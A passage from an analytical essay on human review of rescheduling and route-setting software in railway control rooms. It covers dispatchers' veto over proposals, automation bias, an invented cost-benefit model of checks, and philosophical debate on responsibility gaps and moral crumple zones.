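The signaller's check is not entirely independent, because a dispatcher who may give the signaller instructions has already approved the proposal. The signaller must still be able to refuse on safety grounds. Zieger and Richta do not specify whether a signaller may also refuse because another train order seems better. A click on "reject" could mean either, and the difference would matter a good deal afterwards. They also do not specify whether accepting the proposal will request the route or whether the signaller will have to request it separately. Where no dispatcher watches the traffic, as on parts of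 the Munich–Lindau line, the signaller would be the only person checking the proposal.

### Automatic route setting in Britain

In parts of Britain, software has long acted before the human signaller, through automatic route setting. Balfe, Wilson and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of level of signalling automation on workload and performance*, place control centres with this system at the modern end of Britain's widely varied signalling. The system is still spreading. Hitachi, Siemens and Network Rail jointly brought it into use at the Three Bridges control centre, south of London, in December 2022, according to Rail UK's *Better together… collaboration keeps the wheels turning… signalling success*.

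The program identifies each train and looks up its planned route in national timetable data. As the train approaches, the program requests the next route from the interlocking without needing human approval. The signaller watches the traffic and can override the program, but if the signaller does nothing, the train gets its route.

When a train arrives at platform 4 on an ordinary day, a timetable planner has usually chosen that platform, possibly months earlier. With automatic route setting, an error in the planner's data can turn directly into a route request unless the signaller spots it and steps in first. A signaller who sets every route by hand has a chance to notice the error before requesting the route.

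Railway engineers disagree about how much the program decides. Modern Railways' *Informed Sources* recalls a fierce dispute in 2013 at the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers, the profession's learned society. A past president had written that Britain's traffic management systems contained "little real 'intelligence'" and that automatic route setting could do little beyond following the timetable. Malcolmffc, a contributor to a railway forum, gives a slightly more generous account of the original version. It can choose which train goes first where two lines meet, but it doesn't intervene once one train is following another, and it can't change a train's booked platform. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but the two accounts are compatible. If both are right, the program could have put 567 ahead of 1234 where their lines joined, but could not have arranged for one to overtake the other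 afterwards.

According to Malcolmffc, a signaller who overrides a train's original program must then set that train's routes by hand for the rest of its schedule. A newer addition called Luminate, in use on the Great Western main line, lets signallers change platforms and train order without taking the train out of the automatic system. Signallers have the right to intervene in both versions, but in the older one a busy signaller might well accept a slightly worse train order to avoid the extra work.

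*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, reports an experiment comparing how three levels of this kind of automation affect signallers. Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, is studying autonomous route setting as a possible next step, and its *D48.1 Autonomous Route Setting (AnRS) conceptual studies* (2025) sets out use cases and a concept for it.

### What "joint" means in AI4REALNET

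AI4REALNET is an EU research project on power grids, railways and air traffic control, and its partners include Deutsche Bahn and the Swiss railway SBB. It distinguishes three modes of working, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) defines by what the person and the software may each do.

In AI-assisted full human control, software gathers and combines information and may suggest good choices, but only people act. In joint human-AI decision-making, the person and the software can each observe, decide and act independently. In full AI-based control, the software provides simple, self-contained functions, which might include "let this train overtake at the next suitable station", and the operator combines them to complete a task. Ideally the operator never has to examine how these functions work, but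 if something fails, people must be able to take back control in the smallest possible steps. On a railway, that would presumably mean setting individual routes.

"Joint" has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary use. A dispatcher who approves proposals is not deciding jointly, because the software cannot act. However, Leyli-abadi and colleagues also include in the joint mode a variant in which the software only gives advice, which the person can accept, reject or modify. They think this may be necessary for people and software to learn from each other. Under the definition, ADA-PMB belongs to AI-assisted full human control, but it closely resembles this advice-only variant.

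The project's own terms have shifted as well. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a summary on the EU's research database that covers the year to September 2025, calls the middle mode "human–AI co-learning". That name emphasises learning and doesn't specify who may act. When a railway announces joint decision-making, a useful question is whether the software can act before a person has agreed.

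If both the person and the software can act, Leyli-abadi and colleagues require communication in both directions, so that each knows who is doing what, when and how. Suppose a dispatcher arranges for train 1234 to use platform 3 while the software, working on a different conflict, sends train 567 there. The interlocking will let only one of them in, so nobody is in danger, but the other train has to wait outside the station and at least one of the plans fails. A display could show which trains the dispatcher and the software are each handling, but the railway would also need a rule for deciding which train gets the platform. Leyli-abadi and colleagues do not offer a universal rule, because they think each field has to work out its own division of tasks.

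For higher levels of automation, Mussi and colleagues (2025) propose making the person a "director" who instructs one or more programs, which then divide up the detailed work. A director might tell the software to protect the airport trains and accept longer delays elsewhere. They argue that this keeps people more involved than watching a screen for faults. The idea is plausible, but they do not report a control-room trial of it.

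### One recommendation or evidence on several?

Leyli-abadi and colleagues also argue against the plain accept-or-reject model. They point to GridOptions, a tool that helps electricity grid operators prevent overloaded lines. It uses evaluative AI, in which software presents evidence for and against a range of options and leaves the person to weigh them. GridOptions searches for plans that differ from one another and balance objectives differently, such as keeping the grid secure and keeping the plan simple. They argue that this makes better use of operators' expertise and reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the software, but they report no measurements confirming the effect on reliance.

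The railway example shows what a single recommendation can hide. Suppose that 567 could also overtake one station later, and that passengers on 1234 miss their last bus if the train loses more than three minutes:

| Plan | Delay of 1234 | Delay of 567 | Total, equal weights | Last bus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the order | 0 min | 9 min | 9 | caught |
| 567 overtakes at the next station | 4 min | 3 min | 7 | missed |
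| 567 overtakes one station later | 2 min | 6 min | 8 | caught |

An optimiser that minimises total delay proposes overtaking at the next station. A dispatcher who knows about the bus might reject that and keep the existing order, with a total delay of nine minutes. With all three plans on the screen, the same dispatcher would probably choose overtaking at the later station, which adds one minute to the minimum total delay but gets the passengers home.

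Letting the dispatcher modify a proposal partly achieves this, because the dispatcher could move the overtaking to the later station. But the dispatcher would have to think of that change while starting from the software's preferred plan. A list of options has a similar weakness if the software leaves out the later station. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that GridOptions should also let operators enter their own plans and compare them with the software's, which would help in both cases.

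The main argument against evaluative AI is time. GridOptions deals with congestion up to 24 hours ahead, whereas a dispatcher may have two minutes. With ten conflicts on the screen and three plans for each, the dispatcher would face 30 plans, and choosing one for the first pair of trains might spoil the plans for the next. Evaluative AI therefore seems better suited to a long closure or a major disruption than to an overtaking move due in a few minutes. A railway could use single proposals for routine conflicts and a comparison of options when the stakes are higher and there is time to think.

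### Where the default puts the decision

If staff are too busy to respond, a software plan that goes ahead unless they object will take effect, while one that needs their approval will leave the trains in their existing order. That order may also come from software if automatic route setting is running alongside the proposal tool, because the route setting will keep requesting routes from its own data while the proposal waits for an answer.

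| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who can stop it | If nobody responds | Who carries it out | Who decides by default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One proposal to accept or reject (ADA-PMB) | software | dispatcher or signaller | the proposal lapses and the existing order stands | signaller | nobody makes a new decision |
| Several options with evidence | software | dispatcher or signaller | the existing order stands | signaller | nobody makes a new decision |
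| Human plan that software criticises | dispatcher | dispatcher or signaller; software only warns | without a warning, the plan goes ahead | signaller | dispatcher |
| Execution unless vetoed | software | dispatcher, until the time runs out | the software's plan takes effect | software | **software**, even if nobody has looked at the plan |
| Execution within preset limits (automatic route setting is a close relative) | software | signaller or dispatcher, by stepping in | the software acts if the case is within the limits, and otherwise waits | software within the limits | **software**, within limits that someone set earlier |
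| Full automation under supervision | software | supervisor, by taking over or changing the settings | traffic continues on the software's plan | software | **software**, for every train |

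## Does a person who can reject a proposal really make the decision?

A dispatcher who can reject the proposed overtaking of train 1234 has a veto over it. Whether the dispatcher also makes the decision depends on whether they would have noticed and refused a bad proposal. If so, the overtaking went ahead because a person judged it acceptable. If they would have clicked "accept" either way, the click made no difference to the train order, which was determined by the program and the people who set its weights.

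A reviewer who rejects many bad proposals and few good ones has a real influence on the outcome. One who rejects both at the same rate is choosing no better than chance. Most reviews fall somewhere between these two cases.

### What a reviewer needs

The most obvious need is time. In the invented example, the dispatcher had two minutes between seeing the proposal and the last moment to act on it, which is enough to check one proposed overtaking. But suppose that a busy hour brings 30 proposals and that a proper check takes 90 seconds. The checks take 45 minutes. If the dispatcher accepts nearly all the proposals and each one requires a two-minute telephone call to the signallers, the calls take almost another hour. Replacing each call with half a minute of clicking cuts the total to 60 minutes, but that still leaves no time to deal with the broken-down train that caused the trouble, so the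 dispatcher will have to skip some checks.

A reviewer also needs information that the program lacked, or a separate way to check the information it used. Dispatchers often have extra information. A train operator's control room may have just phoned about a driver who is running out of working hours, and ADA-PMB doesn't plan for crews. Checking the program's own data is harder. If a faulty report places train 567 two kilometres ahead of its real position, the dispatcher's main screen probably shows the same wrong position because it draws on the same source. The dispatcher could discover the error by calling the driver.

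Competence here means being able to work out a sensible train order without the program, at least roughly. Without this ability, a dispatcher can't tell an odd but clever proposal from a mistake. It also helps to know where the program tends to go wrong. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, describe how British air traffic controllers acquire this kind of knowledge, based on observations in two operations rooms and discussions with 12 controllers. One controller said that at least half the conflicts one tool flagged were not real conflicts, and that the skill lay in filtering these out. Controllers learned this on the job and passed it on to colleagues on the same shift. For a dispatcher, a new software version could immediately make part of that knowledge out of date.

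The dispatcher also needs a workable alternative. If the dispatcher rejects the overtaking ten seconds before the deadline, the only plan left is the existing order, with train 567 nine minutes late. A dispatcher who dislikes the proposal but considers the delay worse will accept the proposal. The dispatcher still makes a choice, but only between two plans that the dispatcher did not make.

The last requirement is that dispatchers can reject a proposal without suffering for it. If the delay grows after a dispatcher rejects a proposal, a log could contain a plan that would apparently have prevented it, whereas a dispatcher who accepted the proposal could blame the software. This difference can discourage rejections even if nobody threatens the dispatcher. Dispatchers can already rate ADA-PMB's proposals anonymously, but the integrated version may well record who clicks "reject".

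A dispatcher with 20 years' experience may have all of this on a quiet Sunday morning and hardly any of it on a stormy Monday evening. The right to reject is the same on both shifts, so we can't tell from the written procedure how much the dispatcher really decides.

### Signallers and automatic route setting

The best-established railway evidence comes from studies of British signallers who supervise automatic route setting, software that sets routes unless the signaller steps in. The studies show what experienced staff do when software handles the routine work, but they do not test proposals that wait for approval.

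In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues tested six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, on a training simulator. Each signaller worked three half-hour runs with the same timetable. In one run, they set every route by hand. In another, they could set up fixed paths along which the system routed any arriving train. In the remaining run, they used automatic route setting. Halfway through each run, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, and the signallers had to work around the closure.

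| | By hand | Fixed paths | Automatic route setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload before the closure (1 to 9) | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure (1 to 9) | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Score against the timetable, whole run | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Time spent leaning back and watching, per 15 minutes | 22 s | 236 s | 365 s |

Workload was lowest with automatic route setting, even after the platform closed, but it also rose the most in that run, by 1.9 points compared with about 1.1 in the others. Balfe and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the mental effort of getting fully involved again. That is awkward for anyone who has to check software, because the software most needs checking just when the person has to catch up.

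The difference in timetable scores between automatic route setting and fixed paths was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers did better with fixed paths. The simulator also gave only one score for the whole run, so the experiment cannot show whether automatic route setting helped or hindered after the closure. Balfe and colleagues point out that signallers cannot rely on it to choose correctly in that period.

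The signallers leaned back for six minutes in every quarter of an hour, but they sat up and watched actively once the platform closed, so they seem to have been rationing their effort rather than being inattentive. They also differed greatly from one another, which suggests that the amount of supervision depended partly on the individual signaller.

The signallers also overruled the software by placing reminders, which are electronic markers that block a signal or a piece of track, mainly for safety. The reminders stopped automatic route setting from sending trains where the signallers did not want them. Signallers spent about 14 seconds per quarter-hour placing reminders when the software was running, against two or three seconds in the other runs. This is fairly good evidence that they were still making decisions. It also suggests that they had no equally easy way to give the software a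 different plan.

Six people and half-hour runs are a small basis for general conclusions, but observations of real work suggest something similar. Researchers watched 21 signallers in four British signalling centres for 90 minutes at a time. The signallers spent an average of 48% of their time just monitoring, but this ranged from 16% to 73%, even though sessions on the same workstation had almost identical traffic. Those who intervened least were more likely to say they trusted the software and understood how it worked. The software does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience.

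It is unclear whether understanding the software affects how often signallers intervene, or the other way round. Signallers who understand it may need to intervene less, or those who seldom intervene may get fewer chances to find out what they have misunderstood. Balfe and colleagues report that earlier qualitative research suggested the software's complexity made it hard for signallers to understand and work with.

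### Is there a test with AI proposals?

In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) reviewed research on AI decision support in control rooms, from power stations to emergency services. They found 163 records in May 2025 and examined 25 recent studies in depth. Only two concerned railways. Twenty dealt with whether operators keep track of the situation, 12 with trust and seven with explanations. Users took part in the assessment in 11 of the studies. Mancuso and colleagues conclude that most research puts concepts and technical design ahead of tests with operators, and that railways lag behind the electricity and nuclear industries.

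Sobrie and Verschelde's tool, one of the two railway tools, gives users personalised explanations and shows how they compare with their colleagues. The comparison could help people learn, but it could also discourage them from rejecting proposals. A dispatcher who sees that colleagues accept nine out of ten proposals might hesitate to reject a third one in the same morning.

The review does not describe a controlled experiment in which researchers gave working dispatchers AI proposals, some of them wrong, and recorded which ones they accepted. It may have missed one, because its search terms were narrow enough to miss research on "automation", and its 25 studies do not include the London signaller experiment. Still, nobody appears to have measured directly how well dispatchers detect bad AI proposals. Utrecht University's *Understanding decision-making and human-AI collaboration by railway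 planners* describes a doctoral project that could help. Talha Özüdoğru is working with the Dutch passenger operator NS and the infrastructure manager ProRail to study how AI systems influence planners' decisions and how to explain AI-made plans to them. The project description gives no findings.

DB InfraGO's Frankfurt figures show that staff did not follow about 30% of the proposals, so they do not accept everything. But in each case the dispatcher may have judged the proposal to be wrong, seen it too late or never read it. Only a considered refusal counts as a decision, and the published totals do not show how many there were.

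The most recent large railway study, *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), describes a Dutch simulation of a different technology, trains that accelerate and brake automatically while a driver supervises. The participants were thirteen traffic controllers, who set routes and handle incidents; six network controllers, who re-plan and cancel trains over a wider area; and seven drivers. Each team worked through a set of delays and a disruption, first with ordinary trains and then with automatic ones.

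With automatic trains, workload in the delay scenario rose from 2.8 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale for traffic controllers, and from 2.2 to 3.3 for network controllers. In the disruption scenario, the difference in workload was not statistically significant. Average trust in automation across all participants fell from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5. The automatic runs always came second, and participants said that already knowing the scenarios made them easier. Familiarity should have lowered the workload, so it cannot explain the rise, but tiredness and simulator faults might explain part of it.

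The traffic management system in the simulation neither detected conflicts nor suggested solutions, so these results don't show how well people judge proposals. They do show that a new system can cause trouble when procedures stay the same. Traffic controllers normally deal with delays locally by changing when the routes are set. With automatic trains, network controllers had to re-plan the trains instead, which took more actions and changed the division of work. A rescheduling tool could easily create a similar mismatch. The controllers also wanted more decision support for several kinds of conflict, so they were not opposed to software in general.

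Some of the drivers wanted to see what the automation was about to do, such as when it would start braking, because they could be held accountable for its errors. A dispatcher who is accountable for a software plan has much the same need. The drivers' fear of boredom applies less to dispatchers. A dispatcher who receives 30 proposals an hour is unlikely to be bored, although the supervisor of a fully automatic system might be.

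### Accepting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough independent checking. A dispatcher might accept an overtaking that blocks a platform, or miss a conflict because the software did not flag it. Missing a conflict is a particular risk with ADA-PMB because it withholds unproven plans, and a tired dispatcher could assume that no proposal means no conflict.

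None of the railway studies measures how often this happens, but research on other kinds of control work gives reason for concern. Balfe and colleagues cite an experiment by Röttger, Bali and Manzey in which operators looked up information less often when they had more automated support. They also cite a study by Metzger and Parasuraman in which a program that detected conflicts between aircraft improved experienced air traffic controllers' performance only when it found every conflict.

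Loss of skill would take longer to appear. Mancuso and colleagues repeat Lisanne Bainbridge's warning in "Ironies of automation" (1983) that automation can leave operators more dependent on it and less prepared for its failures. A dispatcher who accepts 95 proposals out of 100 gets much more practice at reading plans than at making them. After some years, that dispatcher may still be able to reject a proposal but not to come up with a better one.

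There is little evidence of skill loss in railway control rooms. Dressler and colleagues list it among the risks of automation, and Dutch drivers mentioned it after the simulation, but nobody measured it. The signallers' lower scores when setting routes by hand don't demonstrate it either, since Balfe and colleagues suggest that manual route setting may take longer. The dispatchers using ADA-PMB today mostly learned the job without it, though their successors may not, so the current pilots may not reveal any loss of skill for a long time.

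A hospital study gives some reason to doubt that explanations will prevent blind acceptance, as railways often hope they will. In the preprint *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a program that recommends changes to shift plans with 12 ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses. The participants received six recommendations without explanations and six with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

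On average, they accepted 4.44 recommendations without explanations and 4.50 with them. Their confidence in their decisions was also nearly the same, at 5.69 and 5.75 out of 7. But with explanations, the median share of viewing time they spent on the recommendations rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share they spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%.

Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. A more worrying possibility is that people checked less even though they still needed to. The acceptance figures cannot settle this because they do not separate the accepted recommendations into good and bad ones.

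The content of the explanations is also a problem. The program recommends changes that lower its own penalty score, and each explanation named the part of the score that fell the most. The equivalent on a dispatcher's screen would be "reduces total delay". By the program's calculation, that would be true of every proposal, including the bad ones, so it would not help the dispatcher tell good proposals from bad ones. "Assumes that 567 leaves the previous station at 10:05" would be more useful, because the dispatcher could check it.

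Showing the uncertainty of forecasts did not work well in the hospital either. When participants had to pick the days with the most or least certain forecasts, their average scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect. Their average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 when the program first showed the uncertainty. Some loss of confidence may be healthy if a forecast is uncertain, but only if people understand what the program is showing them.

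### Using too little

The opposite error is to ignore good advice, as staff do with some of ADA-PMB's proposals when they are busiest. Zieger and Richta blame the cumbersome procedure and do not mention distrust, but they give no figures for how often this happens or why. If they are right, a better interface should solve much of the problem, and a campaign to make dispatchers trust the tool would not address the cause.

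Distrust could still be one reason dispatchers disregard proposals. The British signallers in the four centres agreed that automatic route setting worked well in normal running but doubted that it worked well during disruption. A dispatcher might have similar doubts about ADA-PMB, and with good reason if the disruption has left half the crews in the wrong place. The statistics don't show whether a dispatcher sensibly disregarded a poor proposal or missed a good one.

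Overload can also cause both excessive and insufficient use of proposals. An overloaded dispatcher who ignores proposals today may accept them once that takes only a click, without judging them in either case. A higher acceptance rate would therefore not prove that decisions had improved. The railway would also have to check whether staff still reject bad proposals.

### What would make the review worth having?

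Suppose that 5 out of 100 proposals would make things worse than leaving the trains in their existing order, and that the dispatcher rejects 30% of those and 2% of the rest. These figures are invented because nobody has published real ones.

| | Applied | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good proposals | 93.1 | 1.9 | 95 |
| Wrong proposals | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Total | 96.6 | 3.4 | 100 |

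The review reduces the number of wrong proposals that take effect from 5 to 3.5 and also discards 1.9 good ones. The dispatcher is 15 times as likely to reject a wrong proposal as a good one, but good proposals are so much more common that more than half of the rejections are mistakes.

Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much delay each error causes. If a wrong proposal adds 10 minutes of delay and a good one saves two, catching 1.5 wrong proposals avoids 15 minutes and rejecting 1.9 good ones loses 3.8, for a net gain of 11.2 minutes. At one minute per check, the review takes 100 minutes, which is a poor use of time for a dispatcher with other work. But if each wrong proposal would strand a train with 600 passengers for an hour, catching 1.5 of them saves 900 passenger-hours, and few people would object to spending 100 minutes on checks.

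More generally, let *p* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects. *H* is the harm a wrong proposal does, *G* the benefit of a good one, and *T* the cost of the time for one check, all in the same unit. The review pays for itself if

*p* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G* + *T*

Better software makes the review harder to justify. If only one proposal in 100 is wrong and the reviewer performs as before, the review catches 0.3 wrong proposals and discards 1.98 good ones for every 100 proposals. Even if checking took no time, a wrong proposal would have to do more than 6.6 times as much harm as a good one does good for the review to be worthwhile. In practice the reviewer would probably perform worse, with so few mistakes to learn from.

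A second check by the signaller would have limited benefit. With the same catch rate, it would reduce the number of wrong proposals applied from 3.5 to 2.45, but it would also reject nearly two more good ones. Even this reduction assumes that the signaller's errors are independent of the dispatcher's, which is doubtful when both look at the same data and the dispatcher has already approved the plan.

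It would probably be better to check fewer proposals more thoroughly. Suppose the software could pick out 20 risky proposals that included four of the five wrong ones, perhaps by flagging those that relied on old position data or pushed a large delay onto a single train. At five minutes each, the dispatcher would still spend 100 minutes. If the catch rate rose to 75%, the review would stop three wrong proposals and discard 0.3 good ones, and the net gain would rise from 11.2 minutes to about 29. However, the wrong proposal outside those 20 would go through unseen, and the risky proposals would have to arrive at least five minutes before the deadline, which not every conflict allows.

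A railway could measure its own catch rate by putting proposals that it knows to be wrong into simulator training and counting how many the dispatchers reject. It could also replay rejected proposals from real traffic to estimate how many of them were good.

### Local knowledge and legitimacy

A defender of human review could reply that the average catch rate doesn't show which errors people are good at catching. Suppose two of the five proposals are wrong because the software lacks something only local staff know, such as the gradient where freight trains struggle to restart in the wet, and the other three are wrong because of faulty data or badly chosen weights. A dispatcher who catches 75% of the local errors and none of the others also stops an average of 1.5 out of 5. No test of the software would have found the local errors, because the relevant facts were not in its data.

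This is a strong argument for keeping the dispatcher involved, but also for changing the dispatcher's task. It is hardly fair to ask someone with two minutes whether a plan is the best one for 40 trains, but an experienced dispatcher can often say in seconds whether they know anything about those trains that the system doesn't. The railway then needs other ways to catch faulty data and bad weights, such as automatic plausibility checks and regular comparisons of how much delay each train operator suffers. It can also add some local knowledge to the software over time, such as a rule for the wet gradient, but probably not today's broken lift or football crowd.

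The other part of the reply is about legitimacy. A train operator whose train has to wait may accept the decision more readily if it can ring the control centre and speak to someone who could have decided otherwise. But human review makes a decision more legitimate only to the extent that the dispatcher actually considers the proposal. If the operator learned that the dispatcher had only eight seconds to look at the proposal, the dispatcher's name in the log would not reassure the operator much. Theories of meaningful human control also require more than a person at the end of the process.

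### Which measures have evidence behind them?

Giving people more time is the easiest measure to defend, because nobody can do a 90-second check in 20 seconds. But neither the London experiment nor the Dutch simulation compared people who had more time with people who had less, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The integrated version of ADA-PMB saves dispatchers time, but this will help only if they use it for checking.

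Showing several options would make it easier to reject the one the software ranks first, but so far only argument supports this approach. The researchers who recommend it for the electricity grid reported no measurements of how it affects people's reliance on the software.

Practising without the tool is a sensible precaution against loss of skill, and some of the means to do so already exist. The London simulator is normally used to train recruits and to assess and refresh the skills of experienced signallers. However, there is no comparison between dispatchers who regularly practise without the software and those who don't.

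Helping staff to understand the tool has somewhat more support. Among the British signallers, better understanding was associated with fewer interventions and more trust, and the air traffic controllers relied on their knowledge of where a tool was weak. These findings don't prove that teaching people about a tool makes them better at catching its errors. Showing people how uncertain a tool's output is has had mixed results. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a study by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which 17 lay people thought more carefully and relied less on a program when it showed how uncertain its output was. However, participants in Rollwagen and colleagues' own study often misread such information.

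Dispatchers could learn a tool's weaknesses faster if they found out how their decisions turned out. ADA-PMB's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let dispatchers send feedback to the developers, but dispatchers seem to get little back. A dispatcher who rejects the overtaking at 10:07 may never learn whether it would have worked.

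## Can a decision leave nobody responsible for its outcome?

It seems unfair to blame a dispatcher for a bad outcome if they had only 20 seconds to look at the proposal. Nobody can blame the software, and its developers may never have heard of the junction. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where someone seems to owe an answer for the harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts philosophers into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who believe they exist but aren't very concerned, and those who believe they exist and worry about them.

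### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started the debate about learning machines with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. We can justly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so its makers can neither predict nor control what it does in a particular case.
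3. Its users can't do so either, and often can't supervise it, because it works too fast or has information that they lack.
4. Nobody else had more control over it.
5. So we cannot justly hold anyone responsible for what it did.

The manual for an ordinary machine gives the user control by describing what the machine will do. The user is therefore responsible for normal operation, and the maker for defects. But the manual for a machine that keeps learning cannot describe what the machine will learn to do later.

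In one of Matthias's examples, an executive misses a meeting after waiting half an hour for a lift controlled by a learning system. The manufacturer may be able to prove that overall waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but it could not have foreseen or prevented this particular wait. Passengers whose train gives way to reduce total delay are in much the same position.

Matthias's premise about makers is much weaker for an optimiser with fixed rules. He notes that people can inspect and correct a system built from explicit rules, but can't read what a neural network has learned. ADA-PMB's developers can read its constraints and change a weight that works badly. They can't foresee every plan for 40 trains, but they can foresee that a train with a low weight will often have to wait. A program that learns from old traffic data and then stays fixed is an intermediate case, because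 its developers can't read its rules but can test it before anyone relies on it. The premise is strongest for a program that learns by trial and error on live traffic, because it has to make mistakes to improve.

Matthias's premise about users holds up better. He thinks people can't supervise a machine that handles too many variables too quickly, and a dispatcher with two minutes to judge a plan for 40 trains comes close to that situation. He also considers letting a human expert check the machine's output and take responsibility, but dismisses the idea for his example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available. He argues that with an expert on hand, nobody would need the machine. That objection fails for railway control, because control centres have experts on hand and still want the software.

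The argument's main weakness is that it covers only control over the individual outcome. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads can be blamed for that decision. Likewise, a railway that knows its tool doesn't account for crews, and still relies on it when half the crews are in the wrong place, can't excuse itself by saying nobody foresaw which train would end up without a driver.

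### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias describes only one of four responsibility gaps, and that software that does not learn can also cause them. Large organisations produced such gaps long before AI, because so many people contributed a little to each result. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

A culpability gap arises when something avoidable goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Suppose train 567 overtakes train 1234, and the passengers on 1234 miss their last bus. The dispatcher had 20 seconds to decide, the developers had no bus data, and the manager approved the weights with the whole network in mind. If all three excuses are legitimate, nobody deserves blame. Such gaps can weaken people's incentive to take care and may make victims less likely to receive compensation.

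Moral accountability is the everyday duty to explain one's reasons to other people, even when nobody is looking for someone to blame. If the driver of train 1234 asks why it is waiting and the dispatcher can only answer that the system proposed it, there is a gap in moral accountability. An optimiser can cause this gap as easily as a neural network if the only reason for the wait is a lower total delay across 40 trains.

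Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain their conduct to a regulator, parliament or other forum that can question and judge them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on research showing that digital systems have moved discretion from officials who deal with the public to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. If a regulator asks why regional trains keep losing time at one junction, the dispatchers may refer the question to their managers, who refer it to a contractor that treats the weights as a trade secret. DB InfraGO's disclosures to the Federal Network Agency show that a railway can avoid this.

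Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. People can fail in it because they don't recognise the duty or because they lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A developer who sees the task only as reducing total delay may never think to check whether the same commuters wait every evening. A dispatcher may know that each proposal needs checking but be unable to check them all when 30 arrive every hour.

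A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A partial refund gives passengers some compensation but doesn't explain the decision. If specialists can reconstruct the reason for a plan three weeks later, their explanation may satisfy the regulator, but it doesn't show that the dispatcher could have foreseen the result at the time.

### When the blame falls on the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to human operators who are blamed when a complex system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

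One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators did make mistakes, but the control room's designers had made those mistakes likely. The plant's managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters, one of which clogged that morning and set off the accident.

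A moral crumple zone is the opposite of a responsibility gap, because blame is misplaced instead of missing, but the two can occur together. Elish argues that operators absorb responsibility where gaps in accountability arise. If nobody can question the people who designed a display, the person who pressed the button is an obvious person to blame instead.

Under the aviation certification rules she describes, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If an accident follows the handover, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. The supplier of a rescheduling tool could use the same defence. If the specification states that the software proposes and a person decides, the supplier could argue that a bad proposal is not a malfunction and that the dispatcher who clicked "accept" is responsible for the decision.

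Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians' screens showed an error message wrongly indicating that the machine had not delivered the dose, so they gave further doses. Their only sign of the overdose was patients' reports of pain. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. A dispatcher is easier to blame, because the screen shows a proposal and a button for refusing it. To an outsider, it looks as if the dispatcher could easily have prevented the result.

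### Too few people to blame, or too many?

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of machines. Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is also more optimistic than most and challenges those who fear such gaps.

The sceptics' case is particularly strong for a railway, because many people can be questioned about a rescheduling tool. Managers decided to buy or build it and chose where to use it. Other people set its weights, tested it and decided how many dispatchers would work each shift. The railway can also switch it off at any time. After several thousand proposals, managers know or could find out how the tool usually behaves, so if they keep it running, they have in effect accepted that behaviour.

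Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), calls this "responsibility abundance". He argues that people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck alone. We would not blame the driver, but we would be appalled if the driver shrugged off the death, and the parents may demand an account of what happened. By the same reasoning, the dispatcher, the managers and the developers could all owe an answer to the passengers who missed their bus. Kiener thinks the real challenge is dealing with so many answerable people in practice.

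This challenge is serious because ten people could each truthfully explain that they did their own part properly, and the passengers would still not know why they missed the bus or who will prevent it tomorrow. Kiener's answerability also doesn't involve blame, so a culpability gap can exist even where many people are answerable. The two camps may therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace part of the dispute to a much older one about the place of attitudes such as resentment in our idea of responsibility.

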